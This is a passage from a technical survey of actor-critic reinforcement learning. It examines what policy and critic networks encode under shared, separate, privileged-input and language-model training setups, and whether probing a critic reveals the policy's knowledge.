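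Raileanu and Fergus argue that such features, in a shared trunk, lead the policy to rely on accidental details of the training levels. Their method, DAAC, uses separate networks and gives the policy network an extra head that predicts the advantage of an action instead of the value. IDAAC adds a penalty on features that reveal which of two screens came earlier in an episode. On a scale where PPO scores 100, DAAC scored 162 and IDAAC 164 on new levels, compared with 152 for PPG. On the training levels, PPG scored 145, compared with 131 for DAAC and 132 for IDAAC.

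These methods differ in several ways, so a narrower comparison is more informative. Raileanu and Fergus built a variant of DAAC whose extra head predicts value, and it did worse than DAAC on new levels of four games. They also trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels, and found that agents trained on more levels did better on new ones but predicted value less accurately. This second result fits their explanation but supports it only weakly. More levels are harder to memorise, and training on them also produces a more general policy, so the two trends could occur together even if value features did no harm.

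DAAC's separate critic still seemed to memorise levels. Its predicted value rose almost linearly over one Ninja episode, as if the network had stored how many steps remained, while the advantage estimates showed no such trend. DAAC is still in use, for example in *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026), where the agent's return depends strongly on how far a run has progressed and how much budget remains.

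### Measuring what the features contain

Neither PPG nor IDAAC came with a measurement of the information in each network. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues provide one in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, the source of the assembly-line example. They run a trained agent on its training levels and record the features $Z$, the activations that feed the policy's or the critic's head. They then estimate mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another and is zero when the two are unrelated. There are four measures:

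- **Level identity**, $I(Z;L)$: how well the features identify the training level.
- **Value**, $I(Z;V)$: how well the features predict the return that followed.
- **Action**, $I((Z,Z');A)$: how well the features of two successive screens identify the action taken between them.
- **Successive steps**, $I(Z;Z')$: how easily one can tell the features of two successive screens from those of two screens that did not follow each other.

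Level identity matters because it limits how much worse an agent can do on new levels. If no state value is larger than $D/2$ in size, and there are $|L|$ training levels, the expected drop in return satisfies

$$\text{drop}\le\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\,I(Z_A;L)},$$

where $Z_A$ stands for the policy's features. A 20% cut in level information lowers this limit by about 11%. The actual drop can be far below the limit, so the formula gives a reason to track level identity but does not predict test scores.

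The estimator uses distances between neighbouring points. For level identity, it finds the third-closest screen from the same level to each screen, measured by distance between features, and counts the screens from any level within that distance. Garcin and colleagues used 4,096 time steps from up to 200 levels, or about 20 per level. The count is close to 3 if the features cluster tightly by level and around 600 if they are unrelated to it. The estimate falls roughly with the logarithm of the count, averaged over all the screens. Because value is continuous, the estimator compares neighbours in value as well as in features.

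Distances become less reliable as the number of dimensions grows. *Enhancing Tactile-based Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (2025) uses an estimator of the same family, but first compresses 256 features to 13 to counteract this bias. Garcin and colleagues found their measurements broadly stable when they changed the number of neighbours or the definition of distance, but they report that the estimator sometimes underestimates the information in whole images.

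### What the assembly line predicts

The assembly-line example gives a prediction for each measure. Each level determines the specifications, number and order of the parts, and the episode ends early if the agent accepts a defective part.

The policy's best representation has only two states, "accept" and "reject". The critic's best representation has one state for each possible value, which under perfect play is a count of the parts left. The action can be read from the policy's state but not from the critic's count, which drops by one whichever action is taken. The count predicts the next count exactly, whereas the policy's state for one part doesn't help predict its state for the next. The count also helps to identify the level, since levels differ in length. The critic should therefore hold more information about value, level identity and successive steps, and the policy more about actions.

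The example also shows that the critic's representation would be of little use to a policy. Suppose there are ten parts, 10% of parts are defective, and a correct decision earns 1 and a mistake 0. A policy that can recognise defects earns 10. A policy given only the count has to treat all parts alike, and its best option is to accept everything, which earns about 5.9 on average. Garcin and colleagues give rejecting everything as the best response, because it avoids early termination, but with these numbers that would earn only 1 on average. Which option is better depends on the defect rate and the rewards.

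### What separation changed

Garcin and colleagues trained three algorithms on all 16 Procgen games, each with a shared and with separate representations. The algorithms were PPO, PPG and DCPG, a close relative of PPG from *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that trains on delayed value targets. They also studied four continuous-control tasks in which a distracting video plays over the image. For PPO on Procgen, the features in the separate networks differed from the shared features as follows:

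| Information in the features | Policy | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Level identity | −20% | +35% |
| Value | +37% | +41% |
| Action between two steps | +23% | −48% |
| Successive steps | −96% | +324% |

Both columns use the same shared features as their baseline, so dividing the critic's value by the policy's compares the two networks. The critic's features held about 1.7 times as much information about level identity as the policy's, and about 0.4 times as much about actions. For successive steps the ratio is around 100, but it is unstable because the policy's amount is near zero. All three differences are in the direction the assembly line predicts.

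Surprisingly, the critic held only about 3% more information about value than the policy did, although the separate policy network was not trained to predict value. A probe for the expected return would probably have worked on either network, but results for level identity or the last action would have depended much more on the choice of network.

Separate networks outperformed even a shared network with four times as many parameters, so their larger parameter count doesn't explain their better scores. The training schedule is harder to rule out. On Procgen, the shared PPO network trained for three passes over each batch on both objectives, while the separate policy trained for one pass and the separate critic for nine. The extra passes could have helped the critic memorise levels. In the continuous-control tasks, however, the separate PPO networks trained for one pass each, and Garcin and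 colleagues report the same specialisation there. Their settings for those tasks list no shared PPO network, so the evidence comes from comparing the policy with the critic.

The training schedule may also help explain a conflict with earlier work. Garcin and colleagues cite *Phasic Policy Gradient* as evidence that full separation improves on sharing, but Cobbe and colleagues found sharing critical on Procgen and used value distillation to restore it. They also found that one pass over the data is close to optimal for the policy when the critic gets enough training separately. Garcin and colleagues train their separate PPO this way, with many passes for the critic and one for the policy.

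All four measures concern what the features encode. Only interventions on the activations can test whether the policy's choices depend on it.

### How information could pass between the two parts

The policy's unexpected value information raises the question of where it came from. Training offers four routes by which the critic's objective can affect what the policy represents:

- **Gradients into a shared trunk.** The critic's loss changes layers that the policy also uses.
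- **Value distillation.** An extra head trains the policy's own layers to predict value.
- **Advantages.** The critic's estimates affect which actions the policy's update makes more likely, so the policy may learn features that separate good situations from bad ones.
- **Data.** By changing the policy's behaviour, the critic changes which situations both networks encounter.

Information given only to the critic can greatly improve the policy through the advantage estimates used to train it. In *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026), giving only the critic the fault state raised a memoryless policy's score from 4.8% to 66.4%.

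Value distillation can carry two kinds of information, which helps to reconcile PPG with IDAAC. Garcin and colleagues split the value information in the features with the identity

$$I(Z;V)=\underbrace{I(Z;V\mid L)}_{\text{holds within any level}}+\underbrace{I(Z;L)-I(Z;L\mid V)}_{\text{specific to levels}}.$$

Some value features, such as "the goal is two steps away", hold across levels, while others, such as "a black background means a short level", apply only to particular levels. In the paper's PPG experiments, the policy's value information and the agent's scores rose only when distillation used large and varied batches. Level information rose mainly because of the additional gradient updates. The paper concludes that PPG benefits from value features that hold across levels, and that its auxiliary phase favours these features because it uses data from 32 rounds at once.

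Separate PPO uses neither a shared trunk nor distillation, so only the advantages connect the two networks directly. Yet its policy had 37% more value information than the shared features. When Garcin and colleagues applied extra objectives only to the critic, these often had similar but weaker effects on the policy's features. They considered two explanations. One is implicit knowledge transfer, in which updates based on the critic's advantages make the policy's layers better at extracting the same information as the critic. The other is data collection bias, in which the critic steers the policy towards situations whose images contain more of this information, so more of it reaches the policy's features even if the layers are no better at extracting it.

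To tell these apart, they divided the information in the policy's features by the information in the images $O$ that the policy saw:

$$C(Z_A;V)=\min\!\left(\frac{I(Z_A;V)}{I(O;V)},\,1\right).$$

Transfer should raise this fraction, but richer data need not. The fraction was 89.3% (standard error 2 points) for shared PPO and 90.1% (standard error 4 points) for separate PPO, which is not a significant difference. The value information in the images rose after separation. Together, these results support the data explanation.

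Better play could also have made the data more informative about value, because separate networks scored higher and a competent agent's returns may be easier to predict. A further experiment is evidence against this being the whole explanation. Garcin and colleagues applied to the separate critic an objective called MICo, which arranges features so that the distances between them reflect differences in value. The images that the policy collected then usually contained more value information, but the agent scored worse.

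The test does less to rule out transfer. The difference between the two fractions has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so a real gain of 5 points could easily have gone unnoticed. The cap at 1 can also hide differences, because underestimating the value for the images raises the ratio. For action information in the separate networks, the fractions were 99.9% for the policy and 85.6% for the critic, although the critic had less than half as much as the policy in the uncapped measurements.

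One result points the other way. With MICo on the critic, the share of available level information in the policy's features rose from 52.3% to 60.4%, an increase of about twice the standard error of the difference. Transfer might explain this increase, although training on different screens could also have changed which features the policy's layers learned. Richer images don't explain it, because the policy doesn't choose its levels and the level information in the images did not vary significantly.

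If data is the main route, finding a fact in the critic suggests that the fact was in the agent's experience and therefore available to the policy. The policy may still have extracted much less information from that experience. In separate PPO, the critic's features contained 88% of the available level information, while the policy's contained 52%.

### What a shared trunk settles

With a shared trunk, both heads receive the same features, but they need not use the same ones. Suppose each head is a single linear layer. The score of action $i$ is $w_i\cdot z$ and the value is $v\cdot z$, where $z$ is the list of features. If someone shifts the features by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in a direction $u$, then

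$$\Delta\log\frac{\pi(i)}{\pi(j)}=\varepsilon\,(w_i-w_j)\cdot u,\qquad \Delta V=\varepsilon\,v\cdot u.$$

Shifting the trunk's features along $u$ changes the critic's output if $v\cdot u$ is not zero. The shift changes the policy's action probabilities only if it changes some actions' scores more than others. With 15 actions, at most 14 independent directions can affect these probabilities, and one more can affect the value. If the trunk outputs 256 features, at least 241 independent directions affect neither. A probe can use any of the 256 features, so it may well decode a fact that neither head uses.

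*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports an experiment on the Procgen game CoinRun in which a policy and a critic disagreed despite sharing a trunk. The PPO agents trained on levels where the coin, the only source of reward, always lay beside the wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The critic's output was also high at the end, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to that output.

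The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so someone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have expected it to stop there. Instead, the agent kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there. In training, moving right and reaching the wall had led to the same place, but the policy head had come to rely on the first and the critic head on the second.

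The disagreement appeared in a situation that the agent had never met in training, where neither output had a correct answer to match. It shows that heads on a shared trunk can disagree in such situations, but not how often they disagree in familiar ones. The experiment compared outputs and did not probe the trunk, so the shared features may also have represented the coin.

Sharing a trunk can also change which features the network learns. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that when the critic's loss dominates, the trunk may become good for predicting value but poor for improving the policy. A probe on the trunk could then succeed because the critic's loss trained the trunk to encode the probed fact.

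### Agents that learn from stored experience

Garcin and colleagues studied only on-policy methods, which learn from data that the current policy has just collected. They left methods such as SAC, which learn from stored experience, to future work. Two 2025 papers on such methods measured performance and the critics' accuracy, but not the information in the features.

*A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2025) tests TD3, a successor of DDPG, with a transformer that processes the sequence of observations. Training was stable when the policy and the critic had separate transformers. Performance fell when they shared one, unless the researchers blocked the critic's gradient from changing it. The two objectives can therefore interfere outside PPO too, even in TD3, where the policy learns entirely through the critic.

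Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) show in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* that the policy also affects the critic through the data it collects. They kept SAC's critics at full size and shrank its separate policy network, to as little as 1% of its original parameters. Scores fell and the critics overfitted, with their errors on held-out data growing relative to their errors on training data. To find out why, they trained a full-size policy on data collected by the smaller ones. The smaller the policy that collected the data, the worse the full-size policy tended to do, so poor data caused much of the damage.

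They also linked the networks directly by feeding a compressed copy of the policy's last hidden layer into the critics, but this did little to restore performance. SAC normally uses the lower of its two critics' estimates. Using their average or the higher one instead often helped much more, because critics that underestimated value had been hurting the small policies' performance.

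## Critics that see different inputs, and critics discarded after training

In the experiments on Procgen, the policy and the critic received the same images, so any difference between their features came from their objectives and how they trained. In many other agents, the two networks receive different inputs. In asymmetric actor-critic training, the critic receives privileged information, such as the exact position of every object in a simulator, while the policy receives only what its sensors will provide once it is in use.

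### Facts the policy never receives

Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, used DDPG to train policies for a simulated robot arm. The policy received camera images, and the critic received the positions and velocities of the arm and the block it had to move. A critic learns action values much faster from these few numbers than from pixels, and a better critic gives the policy better updates. The asymmetric inputs clearly improved performance in simulation. Policies trained with random textures, lighting and camera positions also worked on a real arm, without any real-world training data.

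In the simplest of these tasks, the policy moves a particle to a target using one overhead image. The critic receives the particle's location and velocity, but a single image doesn't show velocity. A probe could probably recover the velocity from the critic, although the policy has no access to it. The policy doesn't need the velocity, because its action sets it directly.

The gap is wider in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players can see an opponent's units only when their own units are close enough. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the paper on DeepMind's AlphaStar program, reports that the value function used information from both players' perspectives to reduce variance, but only during training. A probe on that value function might detect an army that the policy had never scouted.

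Critics with extra inputs are also common where several agents learn together. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced MADDPG, which gives each agent a centralised critic. The critic receives the observations and actions of all the agents, while each policy receives only its own agent's observations. From one agent's point of view, the environment seems to change whenever another agent's policy changes. If the critic receives every agent's actions, the effects of those actions stay the same throughout training. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) notes that MADDPG is no longer widely used, but that its ideas, including the centralised critic, have spread widely.

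### What a better-informed critic can teach

As the thruster-fault experiment showed, a privileged critic can greatly improve a policy. But the policy still computes its features $Z_A$ from its history $H$, the sequence of its past observations and actions. Whatever the critic's input, the features can't contain more information about the state $S$ than the history does:

$$I(Z_A;S)\le I(H;S).$$

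Suppose the critic in the corridor example receives the sign, while the policy sees a smudged copy that shows the correct direction 80% of the time. While the policy still turns at random, the advantages are 0.5 for a correct turn and $-0.5$ for a wrong one, as before. When the smudged sign points left, the average advantage of turning left is

$$0.8\times0.5-0.2\times0.5=0.3.$$

The policy therefore learns to follow the smudged sign, and it turns the wrong way 20% of the time. A probe on the critic could recover the true direction every time, even when the sign misleads the policy. If the policy saw no sign at all, the two advantages would average to zero, and the policy would learn nothing about which way to turn, despite the critic's perfect information.

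Pinto and colleagues also tried to put state information into the policy more directly, by training one of its intermediate layers to predict the full state from the image. Researchers can read an estimate of the state from a layer like this, and that estimate is limited to what the image shows.

### Facts the critic cannot see

A privileged critic can also have less information than the policy. A policy with memory can act on something it observed earlier, and the current state of the environment may not include that information.

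Suppose the sign hangs in a side room, and the agent reaches the same fork whether or not it has read it. If it has read the sign, it turns the correct way and earns 1. Otherwise it guesses and earns 0.5 on average. If the agent has read the sign on half of its visits to the fork, the best estimate for a critic that receives only the current state is 0.75, which is wrong in both cases. The policy's choice depends on whether the agent has read the sign, but no probe on this critic can detect that, because the critic's input is the same either way.

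The missing fact can also spoil training. If the trip to the side room carries a penalty of 0.1, reading the sign is worth 0.9 in total and going straight to the fork is worth 0.5. With one-step bootstrapping, the critic's estimate for the side room comes from its estimate for the fork, so it also settles at 0.75. The trip then appears to be worth 0.65 and going straight to the fork 0.75, so training pushes the policy to stop reading the sign. As the policy reads the sign less often, the estimate at the fork falls towards 0.5, but the trip still looks 0.1 worse.

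This bias disappears if training uses complete returns and the critic is only a baseline. A baseline can depend on a hidden state without changing the expected gradient, because the policy chooses its action without seeing that state.

In *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Baisero and Amato (2022) prove that state-only critics have two general problems when the policy uses its history. The first is that the value of a state is generally ill-defined. It would have to average over histories of every length that could have led to the state, and the environment doesn't fix their proportions. In the example, the 0.75 came from assuming that half of the visits followed a reading. A critic fitted to a fixed dataset does have a definite best output, but that output depends on the mixture of histories in the data. Baisero and Amato expect the critic's target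 to keep shifting as new data arrives, even if the critic trains on complete returns.

The second problem is bias. Let $h$ be a history and $V(h)$ its value, which is the quantity that the policy gradient requires. A state-only critic can at best supply the average of $V(s)$ over the states that the history leaves possible, and in general

$$V(h)\neq\mathbb{E}_{s\mid h}[V(s)].$$

The proof compares two histories that give the same belief (the same probabilities for the current state) but lead the policy to behave differently afterwards, so their values differ. The average of $V(s)$ is the same for both, so it must be wrong for at least one of them. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, confirm that the bias also occurs when episodes have a fixed length and each time step has its own value function.

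Baisero and Amato show that the bias vanishes if the policy has no memory and each observation corresponds to exactly one state. They argue that the robot tasks of Pinto and colleagues came close to this, because the camera had a nearly complete and unobstructed view. The state-only critic's good results in those tasks are therefore weak evidence that it would work for an agent that has to gather and remember information.

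### Giving the critic both history and state

Baisero and Amato's repair is to give the critic the history as well as the state. Its values then average out correctly,

$$V(h)=\mathbb{E}_{s\mid h}[V(h,s)],$$

and the expected policy gradient is exact if the critic is accurate. At the fork, this critic can output 1 after a reading and 0.5 without one.

They compared critics that received the history, the state or both on eight navigation tasks. Two of the tasks were versions of Heaven-Hell, in which the agent must choose between two branches at a fork, and a priest elsewhere can tell it which one leads to heaven. Only agents whose critic received both inputs learned to solve them. Agents with a state-only critic did well on one of the eight tasks. On the others, they failed, converged to a worse policy or became unstable.

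Baisero and Amato also recorded the critics' outputs at the fork in one version of Heaven-Hell. The state-only critic gave the same value whether or not the agent had visited the priest, while the critic with both inputs gave a higher value after a visit. The state-only critic received identical inputs in both cases, so its features must have been identical too.

The repaired critic receives everything the policy has observed, so it can encode what the policy remembers. It also receives the state, and probing doesn't reveal which input a fact came from. For example, a probe for the direction of heaven may succeed on this critic before the agent has visited the priest, when the policy has no information about it.

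It is less obvious why the true state helps, because the history value already contains the right information for the gradient. Baisero and Amato conjecture that the state serves as a convenient summary of the history, in which case a state drawn at random from the belief would work just as well. If they are right, developers with an accurate estimate of the belief could train a critic on such draws, and the critic would have no more information about the true state than the history provides.

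Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, show that the privileged input doesn't have to be the full state. It can be any signal $i$ that depends on the state, such as an extra camera view. If the critic also receives the history, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{i\mid h}[Q(h,i,a)]=Q(h,a),$$

so the signal leaves the expected gradient unchanged. It can, however, reduce the variance of the returns that the critic has to fit. Ebi and colleagues propose two ways to choose a signal: a test of statistical dependence that one can run before training, and a measure of how much the signal improves value predictions, for use afterwards. In their experiments, carefully chosen signals matched or outperformed the full state.

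The choice of signal also affects how to interpret a probe. Ebi and colleagues allow the signal to be the action an expert would take if it could see the full state. A probe on a critic with this input could find the best action even where the policy cannot work it out, and a researcher could easily mistake this for the policy's own knowledge. If developers leave a fact out of the signal and a probe still finds it in the critic, the critic must have received evidence of it through its other inputs.

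### When privileged information helps most

An unbiased gradient doesn't guarantee faster learning. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) looks for such a benefit by comparing upper bounds on the error after a finite amount of training. The policy has a fixed form of memory $z$, which may lose part of the history. The full history gives the true belief $b$ about the state, and the memory alone gives an approximate belief $\hat b$.

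If the memory keeps only the latest observation, the policy has no information about the sign once the agent leaves the side room. The full history may make it certain that left is correct, while the memory leaves left and right equally likely. The total variation distance between these two beliefs, a standard measure of how much probabilities differ, is $\tfrac12(|1-0.5|+|0-0.5|)=0.5$.

For a critic that receives only the memory and the action, the error bound contains the term

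$$\varepsilon_{\text{alias}}=\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left\|\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{km}\,\big\|\hat b_{km}-b_{km}\big\|_{\text{TV}}\,\Big|\,Z_0=\cdot\Big]\right\|_d,$$

where $m$ is the number of real rewards that the critic uses before it bootstraps. The inner norm is the distance just described, and the outer one averages over the situations the agent meets. The term arises because bootstrapping treats the memory as if it were a complete description of the situation. For a critic that also receives the state, the term is zero.

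By this account, privileged information helps most where the policy's memory loses the most. In those situations the critic can also contain many facts that the policy lacks, so a probe on the critic would be a poor guide to the policy. The comparison applies to linear critics, and another term in the bound may be larger for the privileged critic. That term measures how well the policy's gradient features can fit the advantages, which is harder when the advantages depend on a state the policy doesn't receive.

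Cai and colleagues found a limitation that the repaired critic doesn't remove. Under standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, the usual asymmetric method can need a number of episodes that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem, even if each observation carries some information about the state. The method does only a little computation per episode, so when finding a good policy takes a lot of computation, it also takes a lot of episodes.

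Their alternative learns an approximate belief $\hat b(z)$ from a short memory $z$. At each update it changes the policy for every possible memory at once:

$$\pi_t(a\mid z)\propto\pi_{t-1}(a\mid z)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat b(z)}[Q(z,s,a)]\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. This method needs only polynomially many episodes, and its computing time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial. The formula also shows how much of the critic's information reaches the policy. The critic can assign a different value to every state, but the update averages these values over all the states that the memory can't tell apart.

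These results concern learning speed and the accuracy of value estimates. *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) notes that asymmetric representation learning still lacks a detailed theoretical justification, so little theory predicts which features a policy will form when its critic has privileged information.

### Critics that receive the policy as input

A critic can also receive a description of the policy. In *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) trained a single value function that predicts the returns of many policies.

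To describe a policy, they used a method called fingerprinting from *Policy Evaluation Networks* (2020). The fingerprint lists the actions that the policy takes in $K$ chosen situations, which Faccio and colleagues call probing states. (These have nothing to do with probes on activations.) Training chooses the situations $\tilde s_1,\dots,\tilde s_K$ together with the value function's weights $\phi$:

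$$\min_{\phi,\,\tilde s_1,\dots,\tilde s_K}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(V_\phi(\pi(\tilde s_1),\dots,\pi(\tilde s_K))-R\big)^2\Big],$$

where $R$ is the return from one episode with the policy $\pi$. To improve a policy, the method changes its actions in the probing states so as to raise the predicted return.

Very few states can be enough to reproduce most of a policy's performance. For a simulated swimmer, Faccio and colleagues recorded a near-optimal policy's actions in three of the learned states, then trained a new network to reproduce only those actions. The new network scored 355, compared with 364 for the original policy. A simulated one-legged hopper needed five states to reach a score of 2,200. The value function also worked for a kind of policy that was not in its training data. A linear policy trained using only the value function's predictions scored 345 on the swimmer, compared with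 360 for the best neural network in the training data.

This critic can evaluate a new policy without being fitted to it, but it receives only the policy's actions. In the earlier example, the tone always comes from the side the sign points to. If one policy followed the sign and another followed the tone, their fingerprints would be identical unless some probing state separated the two cues. Training selects probing states that help predict return. As long as the cues agree, return doesn't depend on which one a policy follows, so training doesn't favor states that separate them.

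An earlier version of the idea gave the critic all the policy's weights, which in principle determine everything the policy computes. For the networks in these experiments, that would have meant about 70,000 numbers, which Faccio and colleagues considered unworkable. Even with all the weights, the critic would need to extract only what affects the return.

### Missing and outdated critics

All of this assumes that the critic still exists. Baisero and Amato describe the critic as "merely a training construct", since the agent doesn't use it to act. *Simultaneously Learning Vision and Feature-based Control Policies for Real-world Ball-in-a-Cup* (2019), a paper on training a robot to catch a ball in a cup, also notes that developers can discard the critic after training. Developers who publish a policy have no practical need to publish its critic, so outside researchers may not have a critic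 to probe.

Keeping a privileged critic after training doesn't necessarily make it usable. The critic for the robot arm needs the exact position and velocity of the block, and a real robot has no simulator to supply them. Researchers could estimate these numbers from the camera images, but a probe on the critic might then just recover their estimates.

A saved critic also describes the policy it was last fitted to. Suppose developers save the critic of a corridor policy that follows the sign, then fine-tune the policy to turn the opposite way. The critic still predicts a return of 1, although the new policy would earn 0 under the original reward. The critic may also still encode the sign, but only because it was trained with the old policy.

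Distillation, which trains a new network to copy an existing policy, can separate critic and policy further. Suppose an expert policy sees the sign and always earns 1, while the student that copies it can't see the sign. The student learns to turn each way half the time and earns 0.5. If stopping at the fork earned a guaranteed 0.8, the student would do better to stop, but it wouldn't learn to because the expert never stops. The expert's critic forecasts 1 in both cases. Cai and colleagues prove that copying an expert with privileged information can produce a worse policy than the best one the student's inputs allow, even with unlimited data.

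Developers can update the forecasts by running the new policy and refitting the critic to the resulting returns. The same procedure can produce a critic for a policy that trained without one. If the critic is a separate network, however, refitting never trains it on the policy's activations.

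## Critics in language-model training

Most of the networks described so far started from random weights and learned only from their own experience. A language model has already trained on a vast amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, and in most designs so has its critic. The policy and critic therefore start with much more in common than those trained from scratch on Procgen.

### What the critic reads and predicts

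The state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, and the critic usually receives the same text as the policy. The critic produces an estimate for every position in a single pass over the answer (*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, 2026). The reward normally arrives only at the end, from a program that checks the answer or from a reward model, a network trained to imitate human judgements of quality. The reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, but PPO refits the critic after every batch to keep its estimates current as the policy changes.

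If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and there is no discounting, V is the probability that the current policy will finish with a correct answer. A value of 0.3 halfway through a maths answer means about 30% of the policy's continuations from there would be correct.

Many set-ups also penalise the policy for drifting away from a reference model, which is usually the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, subtract $\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$ from the reward at each token. Averaged over the policy's choices, this log-ratio is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. If $R$ is the final score and there is no discounting, the critic's target is therefore

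$$V(s_t)=\mathbb{E}[R]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_k)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_k)\big)\Big].$$

In one experiment $\beta$ was 0.15, so if the divergences over the rest of an answer add up to 2, the critic has to lower its forecast by 0.3. A low forecast can mean that the policy is heading for a bad answer, or for a good one by a route the reference model would rarely take.

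### Where the critic starts and how large it is

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Their critic was a separate network of the same size as the policy, and it started as a copy of the reward model. Earlier work had used one network for both policy and critic, but they separated the two so that the critic's updates would not partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. In their comparison, separate networks clearly earned more reward but used more memory. Separation also let them start the critic from the reward model, so the higher reward may come from both the separation and the better starting point.

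*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, each with a 6-billion-parameter critic initialized from a reward model of the same size. The largest policy was about 29 times the size of its critic. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could have been more accurate, but its training was less stable, which made it a worse starting point for a critic, and it would have required much more compute. In preliminary tests, the smaller reward models led to equally strong policies.

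This critic had to forecast the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, so it didn't need to know a fact that the largest policy knew unless that fact affected the score.

A critic can also start as a copy of the supervised fine-tuned policy, with a new output layer that produces one number instead of token probabilities. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) describes this as a common choice when no reward model is available. A full-size critic needs a lot of memory, which the paper puts at 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter critic and its optimiser. Developers still use full-size critics. In *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, the critic is a separate model with the same architecture as the policy. A value head on the policy's own trunk needs far less memory, and *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu et al., 2026) mentions SAPO as a recent method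 that uses one.

### What shared pretraining gives both networks

If the critic starts as a copy of the policy, the two networks initially compute identical activations for every text, up to the output layer, so a probe trained on one would give the same outputs on the other. Anything the policy learned in pretraining, such as the capital of Australia or the rules of algebra, is also in the critic's layers. A probe on the critic is therefore reasonable evidence about whether the policy encodes this kind of knowledge.

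The argument is a little weaker for a critic that starts from the reward model, because the reward model has also trained on human comparisons and the policy may not have. It is weaker still for a critic of a different size from the policy. Two models from the same family may have learned many of the same facts from similar text, but the larger one has probably learned more, and their activations don't correspond unit by unit.

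Reinforcement learning then changes the two networks in different ways. A penalty for drifting from the reference model, where one is used, keeps the policy close to its starting point but does not apply to a separate critic. In the maths experiments of Wei and colleagues, the critic's learning rate was 2.5 times the policy's. *S3AC* (2026), a method for training reasoning models, uses a ratio of five and trains the critic for two passes over each batch, compared with one for the policy.

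The critic need not learn what the policy learns through reinforcement learning. Suppose a checking program accepts answers only in a certain format, and the policy learns this during training. Once the policy always uses the right format, the critic can predict success without knowing the rule, just as the critic in the corridor no longer needed the sign. Conversely, a critic may learn that the policy tends to fail at geometry, although this fact might not affect what the policy writes when given a geometry problem.

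Shared pretraining also doesn't account for privileged information. Wei and colleagues gave their critics the reference answer and a solution for maths problems, and the grading tests and target state for terminal tasks.

### How well critics forecast the policy's success

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested how well a critic that starts with this much knowledge judges a half-finished answer. Their policies had 1.1 and 7 billion parameters and solved maths problems step by step. To estimate the true value of a partial answer, they had the policy complete it 256 times and counted how often the final answer was correct. They reported detailed results for the larger model on MATH, a set of competition problems.

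The critics scored well on the usual measure, explained variance, which is the share of the variation in returns that a critic's forecasts account for. Their scores were between 0.7 and 0.9. But the larger model's critic often gave high values to partial answers that were almost certain to fail, and low values to promising ones. Even late in training, only about 65% of its estimates were within 0.05 of the true value.

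The critic was worse at ranking steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same point in an answer and checked whether the critic gave the highest value to the best one. For most of training, it did this only slightly more often than the 20% expected by chance.

A critic can have high explained variance and still be unable to rank steps. Suppose half the problems are easy, and the policy solves 95% of attempts at easy problems and 5% at hard ones. If the reward is 1 for a solved problem and 0 otherwise, its variance is 0.25. A critic that predicts 0.95 for every easy problem and 0.05 for every hard one, whatever the policy writes, accounts for $0.45^2=0.2025$ of this. Its explained variance is 81%, but it gives every possible next step in a problem the same value.

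The critic in the experiment may have done something similar. Its errors grew as the answers got longer, and Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that it had memorised the early parts of answers, which resemble its training data, and generalised poorly to the more varied later parts. Probes of such a critic might detect problem difficulty well but fail to detect that a step contains a mistake, even if the policy's activations encode the mistake.

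Some of the five steps may have had nearly equal true values, since most steps barely change the chance of success. That can't explain the whole failure, because another estimate picked out the best step with high accuracy. This estimate comes from VinePPO, the method that Kazemnejad and colleagues propose, which replaces the critic with the average result of a few fresh continuations, nine by default. Policies trained with VinePPO also reached better test scores than policies trained with PPO. The 1.1-billion-parameter model matched PPO's peak with a ninth of the training steps and a third of the time.

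### Attempts to repair the critic

These experiments date from 2024, and later work changed how critics are initialized and what they train on. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) proposed VC-PPO for models that write long chains of reasoning. VC-PPO first trains the critic on answers from a fixed initial policy. It also lets the critic and the policy use different values of $\lambda$, the parameter that sets how much of the final reward reaches earlier steps directly.

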